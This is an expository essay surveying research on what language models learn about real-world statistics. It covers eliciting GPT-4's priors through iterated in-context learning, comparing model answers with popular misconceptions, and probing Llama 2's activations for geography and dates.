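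When Lin and colleagues trained and tested the program on generated records alone, it scored between 0.43 and 0.51. The records contained almost no usable relation between a patient's condition and death, whether medically correct or not. But o1 may still have known that failing kidneys or very low blood pressure are dangerous. Lin and colleagues found that it did reasonably well when it had to write only a few features, and a medical expert would also struggle to keep 83 columns consistent over 1,000 rows.

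Long tables pose another problem. Each row a language model writes depends partly on the earlier rows, so a chance pattern in the first ten can spread through the rest. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) is about this effect. The effect could also have influenced the problems Claude 2 wrote, since the model sometimes produced a hundred or more examples in a single reply. Asking for each row in a fresh conversation would remove the influence of earlier rows but cost much more.

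Newer studies of survey data find the same unevenness. *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) had two language models write health-survey responses for two American states without giving them any real ones. How closely the responses matched the real survey depended strongly on the variable, and the models were too unreliable for rare or structurally complex variables. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (November 2026) compared four models and found that the best model depended on the measure. Claude had the lowest error in predicting individual respondents, while other models sometimes came closer to the spread of answers in the whole sample.

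## Expectations about lifespans, baking times and other everyday quantities

A single quantity, such as the age at which men die or how long a cake bakes, is easier to compare with records than a table of invented patients, which can be wrong in many ways at once. Psychologists had already found a way to test what people expect of such quantities, and in 2024 researchers applied it to GPT-4.

In the first experiment, which was on people, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) told students how much of a quantity there had been so far and asked them to predict the total (*Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*). For example, they asked for the total baking time of a cake that had been in the oven for 35 minutes, the total earnings of a film that had made $10 million so far, and the length of a poem whose fifth line a friend had quoted. Each of the 350 students made one prediction for each of five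 quantities. For comparison, Griffiths and Tenenbaum collected the earnings of 5,302 films, the lengths of 1,000 poems, the baking times of 619 cakes and the reigns of 126 pharaohs from websites, along with a life table and other records.

The students' median answers were indistinguishable from the best possible predictions based on the records for lifespans, film takings, film running times, the lengths of poems and the terms of US representatives. Their answers were close for cake baking times, although these follow an irregular distribution, and too high for the reigns of pharaohs. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had to drop a question about the length of marriages because 52% of the students answered that a marriage lasts for ever.

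### How a prior shapes a prediction

Let t be the value so far and T the total. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible total:

p(T | t) ∝ p(t | T) p(T)

Here p(T) is the prior, and p(t | T) is the probability of encountering the case at t if its total is T. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that the encounter is equally likely to happen at any moment, so p(t | T) is 1/T for t up to T and zero beyond it. They used the median of p(T | t) as the best single guess. The true total is equally likely to be above or below it.

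Excluding infant deaths, lifespans have a roughly bell-shaped distribution with a mean of about 75 years and a standard deviation of about 16. For a man of 39, a bell curve with these figures gives a predicted lifespan of about 72, slightly below the mean because the factor 1/T favours shorter lives. For a man of 18 the prediction is almost the same, 71, because neither age rules out many lifespans. An age of 75 rules out half the curve, so the prediction rises to about 85. For a man of 96 it is about 101.

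Film takings follow a power law, which means that the density falls as T to the power −g. Most films earn little and a few earn enormous sums. With this prior, p(T | t) is proportional to T to the power −(g + 1) for totals above t, and the probability that the total exceeds some value x is (t/x)^g. Setting this to one half gives the median:

x = 2^(1/g) × t

The prediction is always the same multiple of the current value. With the value of g that fits real films, the multiple is about 1.5, so a film that has earned $6 million should end at about $9 million, and one that has earned $40 million at about $60 million. Under the same rule, a 10-year-old would be expected to die at 15 and a 75-year-old at 112.

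Each prior produces its own pattern of predictions, so researchers can infer the prior from the predictions. Griffiths and Tenenbaum did this for telephone hold times, whose true distribution was in dispute. The students' answers fitted a power law with g = 2.43, which means they expected the whole wait to be about a third longer than the time already spent on hold.

### Reading a prior from a chain of guesses

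Each student had answered only once per quantity, so only their combined answers were shown to match the records. Critics showed that this match could arise even if each person remembered only two examples, such as the ages at which two grandparents died. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) responded in *The Wisdom of Individuals* with a method called *iterated learning*, in which a person's answer to one question determines the next question.

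Lewandowsky and colleagues asked 35 people to predict eight quantities, 20 times each, in mixed order. If someone predicted that a man would die at 80, the computer drew a number at random between 0 and 80 and later asked about a man of that age. A person who relied on two remembered cases would soon get stuck, because once she had answered with the lower of the two, every later age would lie below it and she would keep giving the same answer. Lewandowsky and colleagues report that the results contradict this prediction. A Bayesian model that used the real distributions came closer to people's answers than the two-memory model for film takings, pharaohs' reigns, film running times and cake baking times, though the two-memory model did slightly better for poem lengths and lifespans.

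In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) put GPT-4 in the participant's place. In their illustration, GPT-4 first estimates that a random 20-year-old man might live to 65. The program then draws a new age uniformly at random between 1 and 65 and gets 51. GPT-4 estimates 78 for a 51-year-old. The next draw is 32, GPT-4 estimates 89, and the loop continues.

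It may seem surprising that such a chain settles anywhere. Suppose that T already follows the prior. Drawing t evenly below T produces pairs (t, T) with probability p(t | T) p(T). Now discard T and draw a new total T′ from p(T′ | t). By Bayes' rule the new pairs have the same probabilities as the old ones, so T′ follows the prior too:

Σₜ p(T′ | t) Σ_T p(t | T) p(T) = Σₜ p(T′ | t) p(t) = p(T′)

Statisticians call this procedure a *Gibbs sampler*. Under mild conditions the chain reaches the prior from any starting point and then stays there.

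Suppose that in an invented country 20% of men die at 40 and 80% die at 80, and that someone who knows this predicts men's lifespans from their current ages. Each age is drawn at random between 0 and her previous answer. If the man is over 40, she has to answer 80. If he is younger, the two lifespans have weights of 0.2/40 and 0.8/80, or 1 to 2, so she answers 40 a third of the time. If many such chains start at 40, the share of answers that are 40 falls to 33% after one step, 22% after two and about 20% after three, and it stays there. The chains therefore recover her prior without anyone asking her for it directly.

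### What GPT-4's chains settled on

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each quantity and took the 100 final answers as the prior of GPT-4, which they identify as GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024. They told the model to answer with only a single value. The table compares how long its chains took to settle with the figures for people.

| Quantity | Upper limit for the start of GPT-4's chains | Steps to settle, GPT-4 | Steps to settle, people |
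|---|---|---|---|
| Men's lifespans | 150 years | 2 | 2 |
| Film takings | $3,000 million | 11 | 2 |
| Length of poems | 200 lines | 10 | 2 |
| Pharaohs' reigns | 100 years | 8 | 1 |
| Film running times | 800 minutes | 5 | 1 |
| Cake baking times | 120 minutes | 3 | 3 |

The two columns of steps are not strictly comparable, because the human chains started from more ordinary values (at most $100 million for films) and the statistical tests differed. GPT-4's chains for films and poems settled only just before the end, so the starting values may still have influenced their final answers.

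For all six quantities, the peak of GPT-4's distribution matched the peak of the human one. Zhu and Griffiths judged this by eye, because the human results were available only as published charts. A shared peak is fairly weak evidence that two distributions are similar. Two distributions of lifespans can both peak at 80 even if one runs from 70 to 90 and the other from 40 to 100. And anyone who knows that small films outnumber blockbusters would put the peak for film takings near the bottom of the range.

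The comparison was also with people's expectations rather than with real-world records. Lewandowsky and colleagues had found that people's distributions differed from the real ones in spread for film takings and pharaohs' reigns, and in shape for film running times and cake baking times.

Zhu and Griffiths also tested two kinds of expectation for which no real-world statistics exist, one of which was the strength of causes. GPT-4 was given the number of DNA fragments, out of 16, that had switched on without a certain protein and the number, out of another 16, that had switched on with it. It then estimated how many of 100 new fragments would switch on in each condition. The program converted these estimates into a strength w₀ for the background causes and w₁ for the protein, and used both strengths to generate the next results. When the protein promotes the effect, a fragment exposed to it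 switches on with probability 1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁). The resulting distributions again looked like the human ones.

If the chains recovered GPT-4's real prior, that prior should help to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions about genes and proteins. In this experiment, it helped only a little. For proteins that switch genes on, predictions based on the recovered prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, against 0.85 for a flat prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. The typical error was 0.19 with the recovered prior and 0.21 with the flat one. For proteins that switch genes off, the recovered prior gave a higher correlation (0.79 against 0.72) but a slightly larger error (0.27 against 0.26).

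The other expectation was about a coin. GPT-4 saw the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. The program then used this prediction to generate the next ten flips. Over 12 steps, most of the chains moved close to 0 or 100 heads. People's chains do something similar. But real coins land heads about half the time, so a responder who relied on knowledge of real coins should have stayed near 50.

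A simpler possible explanation is that the responder merely repeats the share of heads it has seen, answering 30 in 100 after 3 heads in 10. Eventually ten flips will come up all heads or all tails by chance, and the chain can then never leave that value. More than half of such chains get stuck within 12 steps. In a Bayesian analysis, this copying would look like a strong expectation that coins are heavily biased, although it requires no expectation about coins.

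### What the method takes for granted

The proof that a chain settles on the prior holds only if the responder draws each answer at random with the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. In the country with two lifespans, a responder who always gave the more probable answer would say 80 every time, and her chain would make it look as if nobody dies at 40. For films, if she always multiplied the current takings by 1.5, each answer would average three quarters of the previous one, and the chain would shrink towards zero.

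Zhu and Griffiths name this as the key assumption of their method. They set GPT-4's temperature to 1, so that it chooses each word with the probability it has computed, and they cite theoretical work that describes language models' use of prompts as similar to Bayesian inference. The temperature setting makes the answers vary, but it doesn't make the computed probabilities obey Bayes' rule. Some models also sample badly even from distributions they can describe. The assumption may be even less plausible for newer models that reason before answering, because they could work out one best estimate and give it every time.

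The result also depends on how the responder interprets the question. The prompt asks about "a random T-year-old man". In the invented country, 20% of men aged 30 will die at 40, so a responder with a life table would answer 40 in 20% of cases, not a third. That answers the question correctly, but it makes the chain settle on 11% instead of 20%. The factor 1/T applies when one first picks a man from everyone ever born and then a random moment in his life. With Griffiths and Tenenbaum's figures, reasoning from a life table would raise the estimated average lifespan from 75 years to 78, and the same reasoning about pharaohs would raise their estimated average reign from about 19 years to 28.

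A model's preference for certain numbers can also look like a belief about the world. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, asked the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to count the letters in lists whose lengths were spread evenly from 1 to 100. The model was highly accurate when the answer was a common number, such as a multiple of ten, but it scored 0% on most other lengths and never gave most numbers as an answer. If GPT-4 has a milder form of this preference, its predicted lifespans will cluster at 70 and 80 regardless of what it has learned about how long people live. People also prefer round numbers, so the human and model distributions could share a peak for that reason alone.

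### Working backwards from the model's probabilities

*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, November 2026) proposes a method that does not use chains. It treats finding the prior as an *inverse problem*, which means working back from observed effects to their cause. Here the cause is the prior, and the effects are the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer, which researchers can read directly if they have access to them.

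Take two possible answers. For prompt i, let yᵢ be the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the model gives them. Cheng and colleagues assume that

yᵢ = u + δᵢ + noise

where δᵢ is the evidence in the prompt for one answer over the other, and u is a preference that stays the same across all prompts. With more than two answers, each is compared with the same reference answer. Fitting u to m prompts, with a mild pull towards zero, gives

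u = Σᵢ (yᵢ − δᵢ) / (m + τσ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and τ sets the strength of the pull. When there are many prompts, this is almost the plain average of what remains after subtracting the evidence.

Cheng and colleagues' u summarises a model's behaviour and need not correspond to anything stored in the network. They do not assume that the model performs Bayesian inference. They tested the method on three small models, Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. In one experiment, the models had to say how many places a cipher had shifted each letter of a random string. No shift was more likely than another, but all three models favoured some shifts. The larger Gemma model strongly favoured a single shift, which Cheng and colleagues suggest may reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, with its shift of three. Another experiment used questions about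 social groups that could not be answered from the information given, to separate a model's tendency to guess from its tendency to guess in line with a stereotype.

In both experiments the prompts contained no relevant evidence, so δᵢ was zero and the recovered prior was essentially the model's average answer. Cheng and colleagues list prompts with real evidence as future work. Lifespans would be a good place to start, because the evidence is known. For any man under 60, Bayes' rule with the factor 1/T gives

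p(80 | t) / p(60 | t) = [p(80) / p(60)] × (60 / 80)

If a model assigns death at 80 three times the probability of death at 60, the ratio of their prior probabilities is 3 × 80/60, or 4. The ratio of 3 should also be the same whether the man is 20 or 50. If it changed with his age, no single prior could explain the model's answers, and a chain built from them could not reveal one. This check would not establish how the model interprets the question, because answers taken from a life table would also pass. It also requires the probabilities of many possible answers, which companies often withhold for their largest models.

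### The pharaohs

For most of these quantities, people's beliefs are close to the truth, so a model that had learned only those beliefs would appear to have learned the true statistics. The reigns of the pharaohs can help distinguish these two possibilities. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked another 35 students how long a pharaoh typically reigned, the median answer was 30 years, whereas the distribution the researchers fitted to the records has a median of about 16.

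The lengths of pharaohs' reigns follow a third kind of distribution, the *Erlang*, whose density is proportional to T × exp(−T/β). The best prediction of a reign's total length is its current length plus β × log 2. The records give β = 9.34, and the students' answer gives 17.9. A pharaoh who has already ruled for 11 years should therefore rule for about 17 or 18 in all, but someone with the students' prior would predict 23. The students had the right kind of distribution but overestimated its scale. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that they thought of modern monarchs and did not adjust enough for how short lives were in ancient Egypt.

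GPT-4's chains ended with shorter reigns than the human chains did, and Zhu and Griffiths call the shorter reigns more appropriate. This is evidence that GPT-4 had not merely absorbed what people believe. However, the case favours GPT-4, because lists of pharaohs with the dates of their reigns are easy to find online and most students have never studied one. GPT-4 could have learned the facts from such lists without having to correct any bias in how people talk about kings.

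The prompts may have helped as well. The one for pharaohs began by describing GPT-4 as an expert at estimating how long they ruled, but the students were given no such description. An instruction to answer like an expert could make a model less likely to repeat popular beliefs. Running the chains again with the prompt "answer as an ordinary person would" would show how much this instruction affects the estimates.

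GPT-4's training data may also have included the original study. Zhu and Griffiths put the model's knowledge cutoff at the end of 2023, 17 years after Griffiths and Tenenbaum published the study, and some of the prompts repeat the original questions almost word for word. Recall could explain why GPT-4's peaks matched people's. It could also explain the pharaoh result, because the same article reports both the students' figure of 30 years and the true distribution. But a chain requires answers for many values that the article never mentions, which makes simple copying less likely. Testing new quantities with newly worded questions would guard better against recall.

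The comparison also assumes that people misjudge the reigns of pharaohs, which they may not do consistently. The Psychonomic Society's *You may know more about Egyptian Pharaohs* describes later experiments in which people judged these reigns well but underestimated familiar things such as local bus routes. Australians guessed too high when asked about buses in Beijing, which they did not know. If people sometimes get the pharaohs right, GPT-4's accuracy on them is weaker evidence that it learned about the world rather than what people think.

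### Do models repeat popular mistakes?

A stronger test would use questions that people reliably get wrong. Gapminder (2017), a Swedish foundation that promotes the use of global statistics, asked the public in fourteen rich countries twelve questions about the state of the world. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would give an average of 4 correct. People averaged 2.2, and 15% got every question wrong. Scores this far below chance mean that people share false beliefs, and a model that had learned those beliefs should also get fewer than a third of the questions right.

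Gapminder's *Artificial Worldview Benchmark Methodology* describes such a test for chatbots, with 365 questions in 108 wordings each. The code for its interactive chart, *aiwb svg* (2024), describes these as questions that "humans are generally wrong about". A school's teaching guide, WAB's *Factfulness, Inquiry & Global Ignorance*, reports that at the start of 2025 the chatbots did far better than people but still had some misconceptions. The models of that time therefore mostly did not repeat popular mistakes about published facts, though they may have recalled those facts from their training text.

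The wording of a prompt could still lead a model to give a wrong answer when it could evidently produce the right one. Asked to explain step by step what share of the world's waste North America produces, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly chose about 14%. When asked to rephrase the correct answer for a museum poster, it chose about 42%. Gapminder had set the temperature almost to zero, so the change came mainly from the prompt rather than chance.

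A model can also describe a popular mistake without making it. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) had models predict how willing people in different countries think others are to act on climate change. These perceptions often differ from others' actual willingness. The predictions were accurate, but accuracy depended on whether the prompt included the true level of willingness from surveys. The models appear to have used a general rule to estimate the perceived level from the true one, rather than recalling each country's misperception. If a question doesn't specify whether it is about the fact or the common belief, a model may therefore give either.

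People also reliably misjudge how common different causes of death are. *CogBias* (2026) recounts that they overestimate memorable ones, such as plane crashes and homicides. Stories are a plausible source of these errors. *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death* (2024) compared deaths in films with the ten leading causes of death in the United States in 2021 and found that films greatly over-represent suicide and, to a lesser degree, accidents. Neither paper compares a model's expectations with death records. *CogBias* describes tests that make some examples easier to recall while holding the true frequencies constant, so they measure how easily a prompt sways a model rather than which frequencies it has learned.

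Models show clear signs of distortion when they speak as individual people. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) collected 28,800 simulated answers to a depression questionnaire from four models. In every demographic group that could be compared with a national survey, the models' average score was 2.8 to 5.5 points higher than the survey average, on a scale from 0 to 24. Popular belief could explain this, but so could reporting bias, because depressed people have more reason to write about depression than other people do.

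*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found an error that looks more like a stereotype. Among real Americans, political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles. In the answers that models such as Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and Llama 70B gave for invented respondents, political views appeared to explain between 60% and 69%. For confidence in banks, the real figure was about 1.5%, while the figure in the models' answers reached about 67%. Such answers may get the direction of a difference between political groups right but overstate how much of the variation it explains by a factor of 40. A model that had learned only a caricature of each political camp would produce this pattern, but so would one that had learned the true averages and gave every member of a camp its most typical opinion.

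## Where places lie and when people lived, read from a model's internal states

All the results so far come from what models wrote, which depends on the prompt as well as on what the models had learned. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, researchers can also study the numbers that the model computes between receiving a name and predicting the next word. These numbers have no labels, so researchers have to test whether they encode a fact such as a place's latitude.

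### Probing

The usual test is called *probing*. A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and after each layer it holds a list of numbers, its *activations*, for every token. In the smallest Llama 2 model each list has 4,096 numbers. A researcher enters "Los Angeles", records the list for the last token of the name, and repeats this for thousands of places with known coordinates. She then fits a *probe*, a simple statistical model that predicts latitude from a weighted sum of the activations a₁ to a_d:

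predicted latitude = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d

The researcher fits the weights by minimising the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights, which discourages memorising. A second set of weights predicts longitude. The researcher then applies the probe to names not used in the fitting. The language model stays unchanged throughout.

The usual score compares the probe's errors with those of a very simple guess:

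R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the true latitude of place i, ŷᵢ is the probe's prediction and ȳ is the average latitude. Perfect predictions score 1, guessing the average for every place scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, probed the base models of the Llama 2 family, which Meta released in 2023. They used six collections of names and scored the probes on held-out names:

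| Names | Number | Predicted quantity | R², 7 billion parameters | R², 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Coordinates | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Coordinates | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Coordinates | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
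| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

For places worldwide, the larger model's squared error was 9% of what always guessing the average location would give. Replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network hardly improved the scores. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn more than a huge collection of correlations and have the "basic ingredients of a world model", by which they mean a compact, coherent model of whatever produced the text.

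The scores apply to well-documented places. Gurnee and Tegmark took their worldwide place names from English Wikipedia and dropped those with fewer than 5,000 page views over three years. New York's schools, churches and bus depots are more obscure, which probably explains the low scores there.

A probe can also score well when the model has no map. Suppose a model had one number for each country, equal to 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. A probe could give Norway's number a weight of 64, Italy's 43 and Kenya's 0, and predict the latitude of any Norwegian town fairly well. The model would only have sorted places by country, and the information about where the countries lie would have come from the researcher's list of coordinates.

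Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection themselves. To test it, they fitted the probe on places from every country but one, then applied it to the missing country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. In the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to place the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Leaving out a century of historical figures made almost no difference. Leaving out a borough of New York raised the error from 0.26 to 0.43, which is close to random guessing.

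They called the result for countries weak evidence that the model itself encodes where each country is. A model that encodes which larger region a country belongs to could produce the same result. For example, if the model groups Portugal with the rest of southern Europe, the probe can roughly estimate Portugal's location.

### Geography in word counts

The idea that text contains geographical information is older than large language models. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (2009), Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the relative positions of cities from the words that appear with their names in text. They used latent semantic analysis, which turns counts of words in documents into a list of numbers for each word. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that such studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

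Louwerse and Nick Benesh later applied the idea to *The Lord of the Rings* and found the geography of Middle-earth in Tolkien's text. Because Middle-earth is fictional, they recovered the layout Tolkien had in mind. The method works for real cities because most people who write about Lyon place it where it really is and mention it with places nearby.

Modern versions of the method produce *static word embeddings*, which give each word a fixed list of numbers, or vector, computed from the words that occur near it. Unlike a language model's activations, a word's vector is the same in every sentence. This makes static embeddings a useful comparison, because they contain only word associations, and simple enough to analyse mathematically.

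### Why the months form a circle

When researchers plot a language model's activations for the twelve months, the points form a circle in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive this shape from word counts. Let P_ij be how often words i and j occur near each other in a text, and let P_i and P_j be how often each occurs at all. If the words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The strength of association is

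M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)]

This is 0 for a pair that co-occurs as often as chance predicts, and 0.67 for a pair that co-occurs twice that often. Because M compares each pair with chance, the fame of a place largely cancels out. Writers mention Paris far more often than its population warrants, but that does not move it on the map. Reporting bias therefore distorts the map less than it distorts an estimate of how many sheep are black.

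Word2vec, a widely used method for computing static embeddings, chooses the vectors so that multiplying the vectors of words i and j number by number and adding the products gives approximately M_ij. The shape of the embedding therefore follows from the pattern in M.

Karkada and colleagues assume that the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are:

M_ij = C(distance between i and j)

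Under *translation symmetry*, shifting two months by the same amount leaves their association unchanged, so January and March are as strongly associated as June and August. In English Wikipedia, this assumption holds well for months and years.

The twelve months show how the symmetry leads to a circle. Place them around a clock face, 30 degrees apart, and suppose that in an invented text C is 0.8 for a month with itself and halves with every month of distance. Give each month the cosine of its angle, which makes one wave over the year. Now replace each month's value with a sum over all twelve months, weighting each by its association with that month. For a month at angle θ, the months d steps before and after it together contribute

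C(d) cos(θ − 30°d) + C(d) cos(θ + 30°d) = 2 C(d) cos(30°d) × cos θ

Every pair of months contributes a multiple of cos θ, so the result is the same wave again, multiplied by a constant:

λ₁ = 0.8 + 2 (0.4 × 0.87 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.05 × 0.5 − 0.025 × 0.87) − 0.0125 ≈ 1.59

A pattern that the table of associations only rescales is an *eigenvector* of the table, and λ is its *eigenvalue*. Embedding methods build their coordinates from the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The sine wave has the same eigenvalue as the cosine wave, so each month gets a pair of coordinates proportional to cos θ and sin θ, which is its position on the clock face. The general result, in simplified form, is

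wᵢ = √(2/n) × [√λ₁ cos(k₁xᵢ), √λ₁ sin(k₁xᵢ), √λ₂ cos(k₂xᵢ), √λ₂ sin(k₂xᵢ), …]

where n is the number of words, xᵢ is the position of word i in the cycle, and k₁, k₂ and so on are the frequencies of the waves. With the invented numbers, the circle has a radius of 0.51. The wave that repeats twice a year has an eigenvalue of 0.79 and a radius of 0.36, and faster waves are smaller still. A plot of the two strongest directions therefore shows a circle, and further directions add ripples to it. (A constant pattern has a larger eigenvalue, but it gives every month the same value, so it disappears when one subtracts the average.)

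Years do not form a cycle, so their waves need not complete a whole number of turns, and the strongest directions trace an open curve instead of a circle. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in static embeddings computed from Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small model Google released in 2024. The curve for years in the static embeddings has kinks at the two world wars. Years are evenly spaced, but Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that the symmetry breaks down there.

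The theory also explains why a linear probe works. A sum of sine and cosine waves can approximate a straight line, so a weighted sum of wave-shaped coordinates can estimate the year. Karkada and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as the probe uses more of the waves. For maps, they rely more on comparing patterns by eye. They made a model in which the association between two American states depends only on the distance between their centres, and found that its slowest waves resembled the strongest patterns in static embeddings and in Gemma 2 2B. For this comparison, they had to leave out Gemma's strongest pattern, which separated states whose names have two tokens, such as New York, from the rest.

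The same reasoning applies to categories. Words close together in a tree of categories tend to co-occur more often. From this, Nava and Wyart (2026) derive in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that the strongest directions first separate plants from animals, then make finer divisions such as birds from fish. They largely confirm this in word2vec and a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters.

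### Months that never appear together

An obvious explanation for the circle is that people often write neighbouring months together, as in "from March to April". Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on this. They describe the test as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but in practice they edited the table of associations. They set the value for every pair of months to 0, as if months co-occurred only by chance, and left the rest of a table of 25,000 words unchanged. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order. (They left "May" out when computing the directions of the plot, because it is also a verb.)

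The order survives because many other words vary with the season. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A small table with the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, but replacing the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen" made recovery fail. In the mathematical model, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the edit changes only the 144 values for pairs of months. With enough seasonal words, the edit's effect becomes negligible.

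A text can therefore convey the order of the months without listing them. This is indirect evidence of the kind mentioned earlier, like people's comparisons of clouds to flocks of sheep. It also reflects the year as the writers experience it, since "beach" goes with August mainly in the Northern Hemisphere.

### Static embeddings on the same names

If word associations contain so much geography, a probe might succeed on a language model even if the model adds little to them. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested this on Gurnee and Tegmark's lists of places and historical figures. Barenholtz averaged the static vectors of the words in each name, then used the same kind of probe as Gurnee and Tegmark and the same split between names for fitting the probe and names for testing it. The static embeddings reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57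 for year of death, depending on the embedding.

Such a probe could be using the similarity between place names and particular words. The names of places farther east have vectors more similar to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of places farther west are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", which refer to American universities. Similarity to the most informative words correlates with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45.

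Llama 2 does much better than static embeddings. Barenholtz reproduced Gurnee and Tegmark's results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with an R² of 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death. Most of the improvement comes from processing within the network. When Barenholtz averaged Llama 2's input vectors, before any layer had acted on them, the scores were 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as for static embeddings.

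Barenholtz then tested whether the country or century alone could produce the better scores. A predictor that is given each place's country and always predicts that country's average coordinates reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any Llama 2 model. For year of death, a predictor given only the century reaches 1.00 after rounding. On these lists, R² mainly measures how well a representation sorts names into the right countries and centuries. Shared associations could account for much of that sorting, because places in one country share a language and a currency, and people of one century share events and vocabulary.

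To measure how well the predictions ordered places within a country, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the true and the predicted coordinates and correlated what remained. For Llama 2, the correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe, a standard static embedding. For dates within a century, no representation had a correlation above 0.12.

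A blurred map would also produce these low correlations, so they are weaker evidence against a map than they may seem. Llama 2's median error for year of death was 95 years. If its timeline were correct apart from random, bell-shaped errors of that size, the correlation within a century would be only about 0.2. The median error for places was roughly 760 km, which is more than the distance from London to Edinburgh. The control shows that Llama 2's map, if it has one, is not sharp, but it doesn't show that the model merely sorts by group.

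Barenholtz also found evidence of finer structure after removing from Llama 2's activations everything that country labels could predict. A new probe fitted to what remained could no longer distinguish countries, but it ordered places within them better than before, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Removing the remaining structure shared with static embeddings lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, so a linear comparison with averaged word vectors cannot explain all of the order within countries. That order could still come from grouping places into smaller regions, such as American states, since large countries count most in this measure.

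### Held-out continents

Barenholtz also left whole continents out of the probe's training data, because a probe trained on places in every country can improve its predictions by sorting them by country. Every representation then predicted the missing coordinates worse than guessing their average would. R² for latitude and longitude was −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama 2, and −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe. When Barenholtz left out whole periods of history, R² for year of death was 0.19 for Llama 2 and −0.11 for GloVe.

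The theory of Karkada and colleagues suggests that a linear probe fitted without the Americas could misplace them even if the model's own map had them in the right place. If a model stores position as waves, a straight line fitted to part of a wave becomes inaccurate beyond that part, because the wave flattens and turns back. Gurnee and Tegmark's test was easier because most of the countries they left out have neighbours on several sides. A fairer test of the map would fit a curved probe to the other continents, but a more flexible probe could also more easily produce structure that isn't in the model.

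### Telling one Dallas from another

Averaging the word vectors in a place's name can mix in information about a different place. The average for "Iowa's Dallas County" includes the vector for "Dallas", which mostly reflects the city in Texas. Llama 2 can use the words together to identify the right place. To separate this ability from knowledge of geography, Barenholtz used static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. A program called Wikipedia2Vec computes each vector from the words around links to the article and from the links between that article and others.

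These are the results for the names that have such a vector, which are somewhat easier for every method:

| Representation | R², latitude and longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 and 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
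| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match the R² of Pythia 2.8B, a smaller open language model, on places and that of Llama 2 on years of death. But their median error on places is twice Pythia's and more than three times Llama 2's. R² doesn't reflect this gap because it squares the errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent affect it more than many small misses.

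Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison favours the article vectors in two ways. Each vector already belongs to the right entity, which a language model has to infer from the name, and the vectors come from Wikipedia, the source of the lists. Even so, associations alone, when attached to the right article, are enough for an R² of about 0.8.

### A map or rich associations

Nobody in this debate disputes that spatial and temporal structure passes from the world through text into the model. People write about places together with their surroundings, and training on that writing gives the model internal states from which a probe can estimate where the places are. Static embeddings support this conclusion as much as Llama 2 does. The debate is about whether a language model also organises this information as a map and uses it as one. A map would let the model work out the direction between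 two towns that no text mentions together, whereas associations might only reveal that both are in Poland.

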